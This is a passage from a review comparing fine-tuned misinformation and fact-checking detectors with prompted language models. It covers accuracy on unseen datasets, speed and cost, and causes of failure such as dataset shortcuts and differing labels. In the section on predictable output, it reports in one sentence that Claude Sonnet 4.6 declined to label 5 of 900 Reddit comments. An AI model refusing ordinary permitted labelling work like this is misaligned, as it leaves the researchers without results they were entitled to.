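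X-Fact has separate test sets for unfamiliar data. XLM-R fell from 57.7% to 47.6% on claims from fact-checking sites missing from the training data, and to 43.2% on languages missing from it. These lower scores are still about three times those of the prompted models on the same claims. Another fine-tuned model, mT5, fell from 47.6% to 22.2% and 19.2% on the same two sets. Both models were trained on the same claims, so the loss on new data depends heavily on the pretrained model. Shcharbakova and colleagues suggest that XLM-R's architecture, which encodes text but does not generate it, suits the task better.

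The strongest language models appear in Amatya and Setty (2026), in *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale*. They describe the system that the company Factiverse sells to newsrooms, so they are assessing their own product. One fine-tuned model picks out statements worth checking, and another judges whether a passage of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is mixed. Amatya and Setty compared both with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and the small open model Qwen3-8b. Averaged over languages, the macro-F1 scores were as follows:

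| Task | Factiverse | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding statements to check, 114 languages | 0.728 | 0.679 | 0.749 | 0.474 |
| Judging evidence, 28 languages | 0.621 | 0.646 | 0.612 | 0.602 |

The fine-tuned models do not score highest in either row, although their differences from GPT-5.2 and Claude in judging evidence are small enough to be chance. In finding statements, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead in Factiverse's test, whereas trained models led by 13 points or more on the same task in MultiCW. Factiverse's test used newer language models and different data.

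Factiverse's models do best in English, the language of the original training data for finding statements. On judging evidence in English, they score 0.804 and GPT-5.2 scores 0.671. On finding statements, they score 0.905, but the comparison is less clear because the paper gives GPT-5.2's score as 0.62 in one place and 0.85 in another. Most of the test sentences in other languages for this task are machine translations from English, which may be easier or harder than what people write. Amatya and Setty acknowledge this and present the test mainly as a way to compare models under equal conditions.

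Amatya and Setty's error analysis shows one clearer advantage of trained models. Articles by fact-checkers often contain phrases such as "we rate this false", which reveal the verdict. Factiverse removes these phrases from its training data. When they also removed the phrases from the test evidence, the language models' accuracy fell by four to six points, while the trained model's hardly changed.

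### Speed, cost and predictable output

Speed and cost are a stronger argument for small trained models than accuracy. On one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, Factiverse's model for finding statements takes 1.3 milliseconds per sentence and costs about $0.002 per 1,000 sentences. Claude Opus 4.6 takes 1.7 seconds per sentence and costs $4.35 per 1,000, while GPT-5.2 takes 0.4 seconds and costs $0.25. The measured times differ by a factor of hundreds, though the comparison somewhat favors the trained model because it processed 16 sentences at once, while the language models processed one at a time. The times for GPT-5.2 and Claude also include network delay.

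Small time savings add up because a fact-checking system makes many decisions for each claim. Factiverse's system may score hundreds of passages to find the relevant ones. Its trained model takes about 4 milliseconds per passage, or less than half a second for 100. Amatya and Setty measured 270 to 750 milliseconds per passage for language models on the same hardware, which would come to 27 to 75 seconds for 100 passages scored one at a time.

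E-FreeM2 takes 12.77 seconds per post, so checking a million posts one after another would take 148 days. Factiverse's model for judging evidence could make a million judgements in about an hour, but most of the difference arises because the two times cover different amounts of work. E-FreeM2's time covers a complete check, including web searches, while the trained model's time excludes finding the evidence. CCN, RED-DOT and FraudNet need searches too. Only a detector that works from the post alone keeps the full speed advantage, and on NewsCLIPpings that means losing several points of accuracy.

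Developers also have to pay for labelled data before a trained model can save them money. Factiverse used 84,312 labelled examples for finding statements and 46,619 for judging evidence. Lee and colleagues needed far fewer, but their model covers only three claims. For a newsroom that checks few claims, collecting and updating labels could easily cost more than using a commercial language model.

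A trained classifier can return only the labels it was trained on, while language models sometimes answer with something else. Amatya and Setty asked for a strict yes or no in their test of the search for statements, but about 7% of GPT-5.2's answers and 11% of Claude's needed correction. Refusals were rarer. In the Reddit study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to label 5 of 900 comments, and an older version labelled them instead. Better prompts or a second attempt can fix much of this, but each retry adds time and cost.

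Newsrooms may also prefer small models because journalists often cannot send confidential material to an outside company. They can run either a trained classifier or an open language model on their own machines, but the larger language models are slow on modest hardware. In the Reddit study, Llama-3-70B took 42 seconds per comment and RoBERTa took 7 milliseconds.

Factiverse combines the two approaches. Its trained models make the frequent, narrow decisions, and language models write the search questions and explain the verdicts. Amatya and Setty propose to go further and pass a claim to a language model whenever the trained model's confidence is low. This would work only if the trained model became less confident on unfamiliar posts, and they leave testing this to future work.

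## How much accuracy is lost on unseen datasets

The best scores for trained detectors on NewsCLIPpings come from in-domain tests, but platforms and newsrooms need to know how detectors perform on posts from other sources. Xiao and colleagues tested this by running seven existing and new systems on XFacta, their collection of recent image-and-text posts from X.

### Seven systems on XFacta

Four of the systems are detectors that had already been trained on other datasets. SENs judges whether web evidence supports or refutes an image-caption pair. Mocheg comes from the creators of the MOCHEG claim collection, and HAMMER from Shao and colleagues, who made DGM4. SNIFFER is the fine-tuned multimodal model that scored 88.4% on NewsCLIPpings. The other three prompt GPT-4o without any task training: the method Liu and colleagues published with MMFakeBench, a search-based system called LEMMA, and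 a system Xiao and colleagues designed. The test set has 2,160 posts, half of them false.

| System | Training data | Accuracy | True posts accepted | False posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocheg | MOCHEG | 51.7% | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| SENs | NewsCLIPpings | 52.6% | 58.4% | 46.7% |
| SNIFFER | NewsCLIPpings | 56.1% | 71.0% | 41.1% |
| HAMMER | DGM4 | 57.2% | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| MMFakeBench method | None (GPT-4o) | 68.2% | 61.5% | 75.6% |
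| LEMMA | None (GPT-4o) | 77.3% | 63.9% | 90.8% |
| XFacta's own system | None (GPT-4o) | 88.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% |

On a test of this size, random guessing would usually score between 48% and 52%. Mocheg's score falls inside that range and SENs' just outside it. All four trained detectors missed more than half of the false posts.

SNIFFER's margin over chance, which is 50% on both tests, fell from 38.4 points on NewsCLIPpings to 6.1 on XFacta, about a sixth of the original. On XFacta, it caught about 444 of the 1,080 false posts and wrongly flagged about 313 true ones. The posts it flagged were therefore false 59% of the time, compared with 50% if it had flagged posts at random.

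The GPT-4o systems did better, but not all by a wide margin. The MMFakeBench method gave ambiguous answers for 284 posts, which Xiao and colleagues left out of its score. Counting these as errors would lower its accuracy to about 59%, only two points above HAMMER. LEMMA has a much more solid lead over HAMMER, at 20 points, but it wrongly flagged more than a third of the true posts.

### How much of the drop is a change of task

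SNIFFER is designed to detect only out-of-context images. XFacta also contains manipulated pictures and false text claims, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from types of falsehood that SNIFFER was not trained to detect. Xiao and colleagues do not break down its score by type, but their other results allow a rough estimate.

Their scores by type imply that 48 of the 120 false posts in the development set (40%) had an out-of-context image. If the test set has the same mix, and if SNIFFER flagged the other false posts as often as it flagged true ones (29% of the time), it would have had to catch about 59% of the out-of-context posts to reach its overall 41.1% on false posts. With its 71% on true posts, that gives about 65% accuracy on a balanced test of its own task. The change of task would then explain some of the loss, but SNIFFER would still have lost more than 20 points on the kind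 of falsehood it was meant to detect.

RED-DOT offers a cleaner comparison because the task was the same on both datasets. From NewsCLIPpings to the true and out-of-context pairs of VERITE, accuracy fell by 19.7 points for its plain version and by 11.0 points for the version trained with decoy evidence.

MAD-Sherlock, the training-free system built on GPT-4o, lost 11.3 points between NewsCLIPpings and VERITE. It had no training pairs to overfit, so the drop suggests that VERITE is harder or that GPT-4o knew more of the NewsCLIPpings stories. On this evidence, a well-designed trained detector can transfer nearly as well as a prompted model when the task does not change. The evidence also suggests that the much larger gap on XFacta comes from a harder shift to new events, a new platform and new kinds of falsehood.

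### XFacta's own system and the Snopes test

XFacta's own system, which scored 88.8% on the test posts, had an advantage that LEMMA and the MMFakeBench method lacked, because its design was based on experiments with posts from the same collection. Xiao and colleagues fitted no parameters, but they compared eight ways of searching, two ways of cleaning up the results and four ways of reasoning on 240 development posts, and used what they learned to build the system. The final design scored 91.3% on the development posts, only slightly higher than on the test posts, so it was not badly overfitted to individual posts. These scores don't show whether the design suits other collections.

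The system scored 89.2% on 1,200 items that Snopes had fact-checked between July 2024 and July 2025, half of them true and half false. It scored 85.5% on the true items and 93.0% on the false ones. This is good evidence that the design works on claims from a different source, labelled by a different method.

Ten of the thirteen months in the Snopes test overlap with XFacta's own period, so the test gives little evidence of how the system's accuracy changes over time. A search can also find Snopes's verdicts online. Xiao and colleagues normally exclude the sites they used to build a dataset from their searches, but they do not say whether they excluded Snopes here, and other sites may repeat its verdicts. They also did not run the trained detectors on these items, so the test does not compare the two approaches.

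### Ten text datasets and four test designs

In 2019, Janicka, Pszona and Wawer trained simple classifiers on one fake news dataset and tested them on others, and performance fell by more than 20%, according to Dell'Oglio and colleagues. Few researchers ran such tests afterward. Dell'Oglio and colleagues list five comparative studies published from 2021 to 2023, none of which tested a detector on a dataset it had not trained on. The 2023 test of RED-DOT on VERITE was an exception among detectors for images and text.

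Dell’Oglio and colleagues tested 12 methods on 10 English, text-only datasets. The datasets range from 326 articles to more than 44,000 and cover subjects including celebrity gossip, COVID-19 and the war in Syria. Three methods are simple classifiers based on word counts, and three are older neural networks. Two are pretrained language models, BERT and DeBERTa, fine-tuned on labelled texts. Another, MERMAID, is a detector designed for transfer. The other three are the open language models Llama3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Zephyr-7B, which received only a prompt, with or without solved examples, and had no web search.

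The study uses in-domain, cross-dataset, leave-one-dataset-out and mixed tests. The in-domain test uses 60% of a dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The cross-dataset test covers all 90 combinations of a training dataset and a different test dataset. The mixed test uses 100 true and 100 false texts from every dataset for training and the remaining texts for testing.

The table gives median scores for three of the designs. The language models in it are zero-shot.

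| Method | In-domain | Cross-dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.60 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.805 | 0.51 | 0.545 |
| Word counts with a support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.74 | 0.745 | 0.73 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.615 |

DeBERTa scored highest when trained and tested on the same dataset, almost ten points above Qwen3-32B. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on a different one, its score fell by 33 points, and training on nine datasets instead of one recovered only 6.5 of those points. BERT's score fell by about as much, and both models scored far below Qwen3-32B on unseen datasets.

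Dell'Oglio and colleagues call these scores F1, but they seem to be plain accuracy. For example, Llama3-8B scores 0.57 on a dataset where it correctly identified none of the "real" texts, which would give a macro-F1 of 0.37. The difference matters because most of the datasets are unbalanced. Always giving the more common answer in each dataset would produce a median accuracy of 0.57. DeBERTa's cross-dataset score is below that, and its leave-one-dataset-out score is three points above it.

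Qwen3-32B's median stays at 0.77 across the designs, but it could hardly change because a zero-shot model has no training dataset. Its level is more informative, as it is well above that of the trained detectors on unfamiliar data. Qwen3-32B's individual leave-one-dataset-out scores still range from 0.52 to 0.92. Zephyr-7B is equally steady but scores barely above DeBERTa's 0.60, so a detector that needs no training is not necessarily useful.

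In the mixed test, DeBERTa trained on only 200 labelled texts from each dataset reached a median of 0.85, almost its in-domain score, and BERT reached 0.77. A developer who can label a few hundred posts of a new kind may avoid most of the loss. However, the median somewhat overstates DeBERTa's performance. On a balanced set of 400 texts, 40 from each dataset, DeBERTa scored 0.73 and zero-shot Qwen3-32B scored 0.64.

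### Where the losses fall

Results differ widely between datasets, which the medians do not show. The next table compares DeBERTa's in-domain score with its score when the same dataset was left out of training. The second column gives each dataset's baseline, the share of texts in its larger class.

| Dataset | Larger class | DeBERTa, in-domain | DeBERTa, dataset left out | Qwen3-32B, zero-shot |
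|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity (gossip) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Cidii (Islamic issues) | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| FakeVsSatire (politics) | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Fakes (war in Syria) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Horne (politics) | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Infodemic (COVID-19) | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Isot (mixed news) | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| LIAR-PLUS (political statements) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
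| NDF (Notre-Dame fire) | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Politifact (politics) | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The worst case is Cidii, where DeBERTa fell from 0.97 to 0.44. It labelled 95% of the true texts as fake, and it made the same kind of error on LIAR-PLUS and NDF. On XFacta, the trained detectors made the opposite error, accepting most false posts. The direction of the error depends on the new data, so a developer can't prepare for the loss by making a detector stricter or more lenient in advance.

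Trained detectors still outperformed language models on some unseen datasets. DeBERTa beat every language model on Isot, where the best of them scored 0.76. On Horne, MERMAID scored 0.83 and DeBERTa 0.74, against 0.73 for Qwen3-32B with solved examples. On FakeVsSatire, BERT and MERMAID scored 0.63, and the best language model scored 0.58. MERMAID also led narrowly on Politifact, with 0.81 against 0.79.

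Two of these wins partly reflect how the datasets define "real". FakeVsSatire contains only fake news and satire, and it counts the satire as real. Horne puts satire and real news in the same class. The language models labelled almost all the satire in FakeVsSatire as fake, which is reasonable if the question is whether a story is true. Dell'Oglio and colleagues repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test without these two datasets. DeBERTa's median on the other eight rose only from 0.555 to 0.565, so the treatment of satire does not explain its losses elsewhere.

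Some of the figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. The in-domain test for Horne has only 66 texts, and DeBERTa averaged 0.89 there over five training runs instead of 0.95. The leave-one-dataset-out scores for logistic regression, one of the word-count methods, are identical to BERT's in every column, evidently because of a copying error. BERT's scores agree with the separate results for true and fake texts, so the error does not affect its median of 0.545.

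Dell'Oglio and colleagues used the Friedman test, which compares the methods' average ranks across tests, to check whether the differences between methods could be due to chance. They then used the Nemenyi test to compare the methods in pairs. In the cross-dataset design, the language models differed significantly from all the trained detectors, which did not differ significantly from one another. The overall result was significant far beyond any usual threshold, but it overstates the certainty because the 90 combinations reuse the same ten test datasets and a zero-shot model's scores repeat across them.

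In the leave-one-dataset-out design, the only significant differences were between Qwen3-32B and a few of the other methods. Dell'Oglio and colleagues suggest that the larger training set partly hides the trained detectors' problems. The Nemenyi test is also weak here because, with ten datasets and fifteen entries to rank, two methods must differ by about seven places in average rank for the difference to be significant. Qwen3-32B scored higher than DeBERTa on seven of the ten datasets, often by a wide margin, but that isn't enough for statistical significance.

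### Systems that search for evidence

The language models in that study had to answer from the text alone, while most training-free systems for real use also search for evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on both retrieving evidence and giving a verdict, using four datasets of text claims. AVeriTeC contains political and social claims from fact-checking sites, SciFact biomedical claims written by experts, and ClimateCheck climate claims from social media. ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia passages.

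The table shows accuracy for AIC CTU, SANCTUARY and the main alternatives. AIC CTU, by Ullrich and Drchal, won the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, which limited entrants to open models that could run on one graphics card. SANCTUARY came second. The AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER datasets have four possible verdicts, and the other two have three.

| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
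| Random guessing | 27.9% | 33.4% | 34.9% | 24.2% |
| Longformer, fine-tuned, claim only | 57.5% | 46.1% | 61.8% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, zero-shot, claim only | 64.0% | 47.0% | 53.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, zero-shot, with evidence | 70.8% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| SANCTUARY | 70.9% | 70.2% | 37.0% | 44.6% |
| AIC CTU | 60.6% | 56.6% | 39.7% | 45.2% |

On ClimateCheck, the fine-tuned models clearly outperformed Llama. Longformer scored 61.8% and another small model, DistilRoBERTa, scored 61.7%. Even a simple classifier based on word counts reached 60.2%. Llama scored 53% to 54%, depending on its size, when given only the claim, and 28% to 35% when it also received retrieved evidence.

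Usmanova and colleagues trained the detectors separately on each dataset's own training claims, so this result shows the value of labels from the right domain, not that trained detectors transfer well. The fine-tuned models read only the claim, without any evidence, so they must have relied on patterns in the wording. Labels from the right domain gave no such advantage on ClimateFEVER, where Longformer, both contest systems and Llama with evidence all scored between 44% and 46%.

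The evidence on transfer comes from the two contest systems, SANCTUARY and AIC CTU, which their developers designed for AVeriTeC. SANCTUARY's accuracy stayed at about 70% on SciFact but fell to 37.0% on ClimateCheck, two points above random guessing. Much of the drop came from search. SANCTUARY's first five results included 65% of the relevant abstracts for SciFact claims but only 12% for ClimateCheck claims. For AIC CTU, the figures were 73% and 10%. ClimateCheck's informal posts share few words with the 394,269 scientific abstracts in its collection.

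When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved evidence with passages that human annotators had selected, Llama's accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points, depending on the dataset and model size. A system that searches for evidence can therefore lose accuracy under domain shift even if it was never trained on the task, because its search method may suit some kinds of claims and document collections better than others.

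Newer language models may change the comparison with fine-tuned ones. In an additional experiment, Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a sample of claims from two of the datasets under three conditions:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved automatically | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Selected by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

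Claude, given no evidence, scored seven points higher on 55 ClimateCheck claims than Longformer had on the full test set. With so few claims, the margin of error is about twelve points, so the two could be equal. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that the fine-tuned models' lead over Llama, a 2024 model, would hold against current models.

Poor evidence cut Claude's accuracy on AVeriTeC by more than half. One likely reason is that the prompt told it to answer "not enough information" when the evidence could not settle a claim, and few AVeriTeC claims have that label. Letting Claude request a second search raised its accuracy to 47.6% on AVeriTeC but lowered it to 56.4% on ClimateCheck. Both were below its accuracy without search. These results do not show whether Claude reasoned its way to its answers or remembered them.

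Usmanova and colleagues also examined 40 wrong predictions and asked two language models to judge whether the system or the label was wrong. Both judged that 38% of the cases involved a mistaken or debatable label. They therefore treat differences of less than about five points as noise, which means the leading systems on ClimateFEVER cannot be ranked.

### Finding claims in tweets

*Less Can be More* (Bell, 2025) measured how much accuracy models lose on unseen data when the task is to find sentences that contain a checkable claim. The training and test data came from 12,997 sentences in political speeches, debates and fact-checks. Bell fine-tuned several small models on 80% of these sentences and compared the models with Factcheck-GPT, which prompts GPT-3.5. Bell then tested all the models on 911 tweets without further training.

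| Model | Accuracy, original domain | Accuracy, tweets | F1, original domain | F1, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 91.7% | 63.3% | 0.911 | 0.774 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 82.4% | 68.0% | 0.815 | 0.788 |

The small model did better in its own domain and the language model did better on the tweets, as Bell emphasises. But the F1 scores make BERT's result on the tweets look much better than it was. People had labelled 63% of the tweets as claims, so a program that always answered "claim" would have an accuracy of 63.0% and an F1 of 0.773. BERT found 99.8% of the claims by labelling nearly every tweet as one, so it could barely tell claims from other tweets.

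Factcheck-GPT classified only about 43 more tweets correctly than BERT, and its F1 was only 0.015 higher than always answering "claim" would give. Its accuracy was 14 points lower than on the original domain, even though it had not been trained on those sentences and so could not have overfit to them. The tweets, with their slang, hashtags and different labelling, were probably harder for any model, so BERT's training does not explain all of its 28-point fall.

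Bell also reports that fine-tuning made a small Llama model worse on the tweets, but its published accuracy rose from 60.7% to 63.4% and its F1 from 0.710 to 0.774. Only precision fell, from 0.663 to 0.633. Like BERT, the fine-tuned Llama labelled almost everything a claim, which happened to score better on these tweets than the original model's attempts to separate claims from non-claims.

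## Why trained detectors fail on unseen datasets

Trained detectors usually lose much more performance than prompted ones on unseen datasets, and a harder test, such as Bell's tweets, does not explain this gap. Four differences between an old dataset and a new one can explain it. The old data may contain shortcuts, features that predict the label for reasons unrelated to truth. The new posts may concern unfamiliar people, places and events. They may also mislead in ways the old posts did not. Finally, the two datasets' labellers may have meant different things by "true" and "false". Most new datasets combine several of these differences, so the best evidence for each comes from experiments within a single dataset.

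### Shortcuts left by automatic re-pairing

A program made the false pairs in NewsCLIPpings by matching captions with photographs from other stories. Newspaper editors choose photographs to suit their stories, so real pairs usually fit closely, and even a good substitute tends to fit a little worse. A detector can therefore learn a shortcut, judging how well the photograph and caption fit without checking any facts.

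In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) tested how well a detector performs using only similarity scores. Their method, MUSE, takes a post's photograph and caption, along with the closest-matching picture and text from a web search. CLIP turns each of these four items into a vector, and MUSE calculates the cosine similarity for each of the six possible pairs. A small classifier trained on NewsCLIPpings receives only these six numbers.

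| Similarities the classifier receives | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE, true and out-of-context pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and caption | 80.7% | 70.9% |
| Photograph and retrieved picture | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Caption and retrieved text | 71.8% | 52.2% |
| All six | 90.0% | 80.5% |

With all six numbers, the classifier scored about the same as RED-DOT on NewsCLIPpings and higher than SNIFFER. The pattern is also very easy to learn. Another classifier still had high accuracy when Papadopoulos and colleagues trained it on about 710 pairs, 1% of the training set.

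The 80.7% result from photograph and caption alone is surprising because Luo and colleagues had filtered NewsCLIPpings to make CLIP's matching score useless. They built the filter around one version of CLIP, which probably left a difference between true and false pairs that a larger version could detect. The median similarity in the larger version was 0.27 for true pairs and 0.19 for false ones.

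The web evidence also gives a clue to which pairs are true. All the true pairs come from four major news outlets, so a search with a true caption often finds the original photograph or a very similar one. The median similarity between the photograph and the retrieved picture was 0.91 for true pairs and 0.69 for false ones. Between the caption and the retrieved text, it was 0.63 for true pairs and 0.32 for false ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues had deleted exact copies from the same website, but many close matches evidently remained.

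Low similarity between an image and its caption is still a valid clue that the image is out of context, since a photograph of the wrong event often matches the caption poorly. This is why MUSE kept much of its accuracy on VERITE's out-of-context pairs, but the clue fails when someone chooses a photograph that matches the caption.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector flags every photograph-caption pair whose similarity falls below a fixed cut-off. On 100 automatically created mismatches and 100 true pairs, it catches 85 mismatches and wrongly flags 10 true pairs, so its accuracy is 87.5%. In a second dataset of the same size, people trying to deceive have chosen mismatched photographs that suit the story, and the true pairs have looser captions than a newspaper would write. The same detector catches only 25 mismatches and wrongly flags 15 true pairs, so its accuracy falls to 55%.

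### Shortcuts in one half of the post

A detector can do well on some supposedly multimodal datasets using only the picture or only the text. In the paper that introduced VERITE, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the same small network on pictures alone, captions alone, and both together.

On VMU-Twitter, a widely used collection of tweets with images, the image-only detector scored 83.7%, while two versions that also received the text scored 80.5% and 79.7%. These detectors were tuned on the test set to allow comparison with earlier work that had done the same. When they were tuned on separate validation data, the image-only detector still scored highest, with 81.0% against 77.3% and 76.7%.

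The training data has more than 16,000 tweets but only 410 images, many of them manipulated, so a detector can learn to judge the images and ignore the words. The detector that received both text and images gave the same answer for one image under three different captions.

COSMOS, a collection of true image-caption pairs from news sites and false ones from Snopes, has the opposite problem. A detector can catch many of its false claims from the wording alone. The best detector on it read only the caption and scored 72.6%, while its two counterparts that used both the caption and the image scored 66.9% and 61.8%. Of the 200 pairs the researchers examined, 48% were false claims with an image that only illustrated or repeated them.

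Programs that falsify captions leave traces in the text as well. When a program replaced names in captions with random ones, a caption-only detector scored 82.6% at identifying the altered captions.

A detector trained on Fakeddit, a large collection of Reddit posts, learned such patterns and did poorly on other datasets. Given both the caption and the image, it scored 94.5% on Fakeddit's own test set, while detectors given only one of the two scored about 90%. The detector with both inputs scored 52.5% on COSMOS. On VERITE, it scored 48.3% on true and out-of-context pairs and 53.6% on true and miscaptioned ones.

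Text datasets contain similar shortcuts. Isot's true articles all come from Reuters, while its fake ones come from websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. A detector can therefore separate them by recognising Reuters' house style. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, trained six pretrained language models on Isot headlines, and all scored between 98.5% and 99.9%. Dell'Oglio and colleagues found that DeBERTa learned Isot almost perfectly but averaged only 0.47 on the other broad datasets and 0.46 on the narrow ones.

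Iceland found that AdaBoost, a simpler detector that combined 50 one-word rules, transferred better than the language models. This is not clear evidence that simpler detectors learn fewer of these patterns, because the result depends partly on class balance. AdaBoost's F1 scores were at least 74.8 on two datasets in which about 75% and 66% of the items were true. If "true" is the class that F1 measures, a program that always answered "true" would score about 86 and 80. Most titles in those datasets contained none of the 50 words, so AdaBoost may have given its default answer.

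Dell'Oglio and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes DeBERTa made on its own training domains. With more than 99% confidence, it labelled as fake a World Health Organization tweet full of account names, a true statement that cancer costs over $20 billion a year, and a post expressing horror at the Notre-Dame fire. They suggest that it had learned to associate hashtags, large numbers and emotional language with falsehood. This fits the other evidence, but they chose a few examples and did not measure how often each pattern caused errors.

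### New people, places and events

A name can act as a shortcut when a dataset covers few events. *True or False* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2021) fine-tuned BERT on two small collections of tweets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, and looked for words that received most of the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to the model's reading of a sentence. These words included "Obama" in both collections, "Paul" in Twitter15 and "Sydney" in Twitter16. More than 90% of the tweets that mentioned Obama were false. "Paul" came largely from tweets about the death of the actor Paul Walker, and "Sydney" from reports of a hostage-taking in a café there. The models associated both names with truth.

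Ni and colleagues tested whether BERT relied on the names by rewriting the tweets that contained them to mean the opposite and reversing their labels. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 73.1% on Twitter15 and from 91.1% to 68.6% on Twitter16. The 16.6-point drop on Twitter15 equals the percentage of its tweets that mention Obama or Paul. If the test set had the same percentage, BERT's prediction stayed the same for nearly every rewritten tweet.

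Part of the loss may come from BERT's poor handling of negation, because many of the rewritten tweets differed from the originals only by a word such as "not". The researchers tested the effect of names more directly with a few examples. The model trained on Twitter15 classified "Human blood is generally blue" as false, but as true when they added "in Sydney". Its classification of a claim about living forever also changed from false to true when they replaced "Some people" with "Paul Walker".

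Detectors with this habit have little to rely on when the news changes. In one collection of tweets, a hostage-taking makes "Sydney" a sign of truth for a few weeks, but later posts about the city can be true or false. Ni and colleagues also tested their detectors on 200 common-sense statements, half of them false, such as a claim that penguins live in Africa. Detectors that scored 85% to 91% on their own datasets scored 48% to 52% on these statements.

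Shared subject matter seems to reduce the loss in performance. A detector trained on Twitter15 had an F1 of 0.61 on Twitter16, while detectors trained on three less similar datasets scored between 0.26 and 0.47. But the same researchers compiled both Twitter datasets, which also share a platform and a way of assigning labels. The F1 of 0.61 is still far below the 0.91 of a detector trained on Twitter16 itself.

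Dell'Oglio and colleagues examined subject matter on a larger scale by separating broad datasets from narrow ones that cover a single topic or event. They conclude that detectors do best when the training and test data are both broad or both narrow. When averaged, their figures for DeBERTa support this only for broad datasets. DeBERTa scored 0.58 on broad datasets after training on another broad dataset and 0.53 after training on a narrow one. On narrow datasets, it scored about 0.51 either way.

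They also separated datasets of news articles from those that contain short posts or a mixture. Training on the same format as the test data raised DeBERTa's average on articles from 0.55 to 0.57 and lowered it slightly on the others. They describe mismatched format as a substantial cause of failure in its own right, but these changes are tiny compared with DeBERTa's average of 0.83 on its own datasets. Matching breadth or format therefore recovers almost none of the loss. Matching the subject might recover more, because the narrow datasets cover subjects as different as COVID-19 and the Notre-Dame fire.

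The evidence that ageing data causes poor transfer is weaker. *Fake News Detection* (Kuntur, Wróblewska and colleagues, 2025), a survey of datasets, lists ageing as a cause but does not measure its effect. Dell'Oglio and colleagues did not control for when posts appeared. The claims in the AVerImaTeC contest are in chronological order, but the share of refuted claims also changed, so the effect of time cannot be isolated. A clean test would compare earlier and later posts from the same sources, labelled by the same people under the same rules.

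### New kinds of falsehood

MUSE gives unusually clear evidence on new kinds of falsehood, because VERITE sets the same true pairs against two types of misleading pair.

| MUSE result | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE |
|---|---|---|
| True pairs accepted | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| Out-of-context pairs caught | 87.7% | 70.8% |
| Miscaptioned pairs caught | Not in the dataset | 12.4% |

MUSE flagged 12.4% of the miscaptioned pairs and 10.1% of the true ones, so it barely distinguished the two. Its accuracy on those two types together was 51.2%. A larger network by Papadopoulos and colleagues that uses the same similarities reached 93.3% accuracy on NewsCLIPpings, but flagged only 13.0% of the miscaptioned pairs.

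Trained detectors fail on VERITE because one useful signal is weak there and the other is reversed. A caption that wrongly places the Murmansk bridge collapse in the war in Ukraine still describes a collapsed bridge, so it fits the picture well. Across VERITE, the median similarity between photograph and caption was 0.31 for true pairs and 0.29 for miscaptioned ones. High similarity between caption and retrieved text was a sign of truth on NewsCLIPpings, but on VERITE the median was 0.46 for miscaptioned pairs and 0.32 for true ones, probably because searches for well-known miscaptioned pictures find pages that repeat or debunk the false claim.

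Adding made-up examples of the missing kind of falsehood to the training data has helped only a little. In their earlier work on VERITE, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained detectors to classify image-caption pairs as true, out-of-context or miscaptioned. For the miscaptioned class, they used captions with swapped names, or real news photographs that a program had matched with false captions from Reddit. The best overall accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

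Across eight mixtures of training data, the detectors correctly identified 13.0% to 35.2% of the miscaptioned pairs. Yet detectors trained to separate true pairs from the same kinds of synthetic falsehood scored 70% to 94% on held-out synthetic examples. Synthetic falsehoods may therefore contain patterns of their own, which a detector can learn to spot instead of the falsehood itself.

### Labels that mean different things

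The same post can receive different labels in different datasets without any labelling error. FakeVsSatire and Horne, for example, count satire as real. NewsBag took its misleading examples from humour sites, including The Onion, according to Papadopoulos and colleagues. Fakeddit gives satire its own class in its six-class version. An article from The Onion could therefore be labelled "real", "fake" or "satire", depending on the dataset.

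Fakeddit also differs from other datasets in what it counts as misleading. In a rough check of 300 samples, the researchers judged that only 14% were misinformation in which image and text worked together. Another 45% misled mainly through one of the two, usually a manipulated image. The remaining 40% or so were mostly memes, visual jokes and other content that people do not usually consider misinformation, so a detector trained on Fakeddit may learn to recognise jokes.

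Rating scales cause a different problem, because a mixed claim could be labelled real, labelled fake or left out, depending on the dataset and the researcher. PolitiFact sorts the statements in the LIAR dataset into six grades: "pants-on-fire", "false", "barely-true", "half-true", "mostly-true" and "true". Dell'Oglio and colleagues used an extended version, LIAR-PLUS, and divided the scale into fake and real between "barely-true" and "half-true". Iceland left out both of those grades, but in the same study counted partially false articles about COVID-19 as false.

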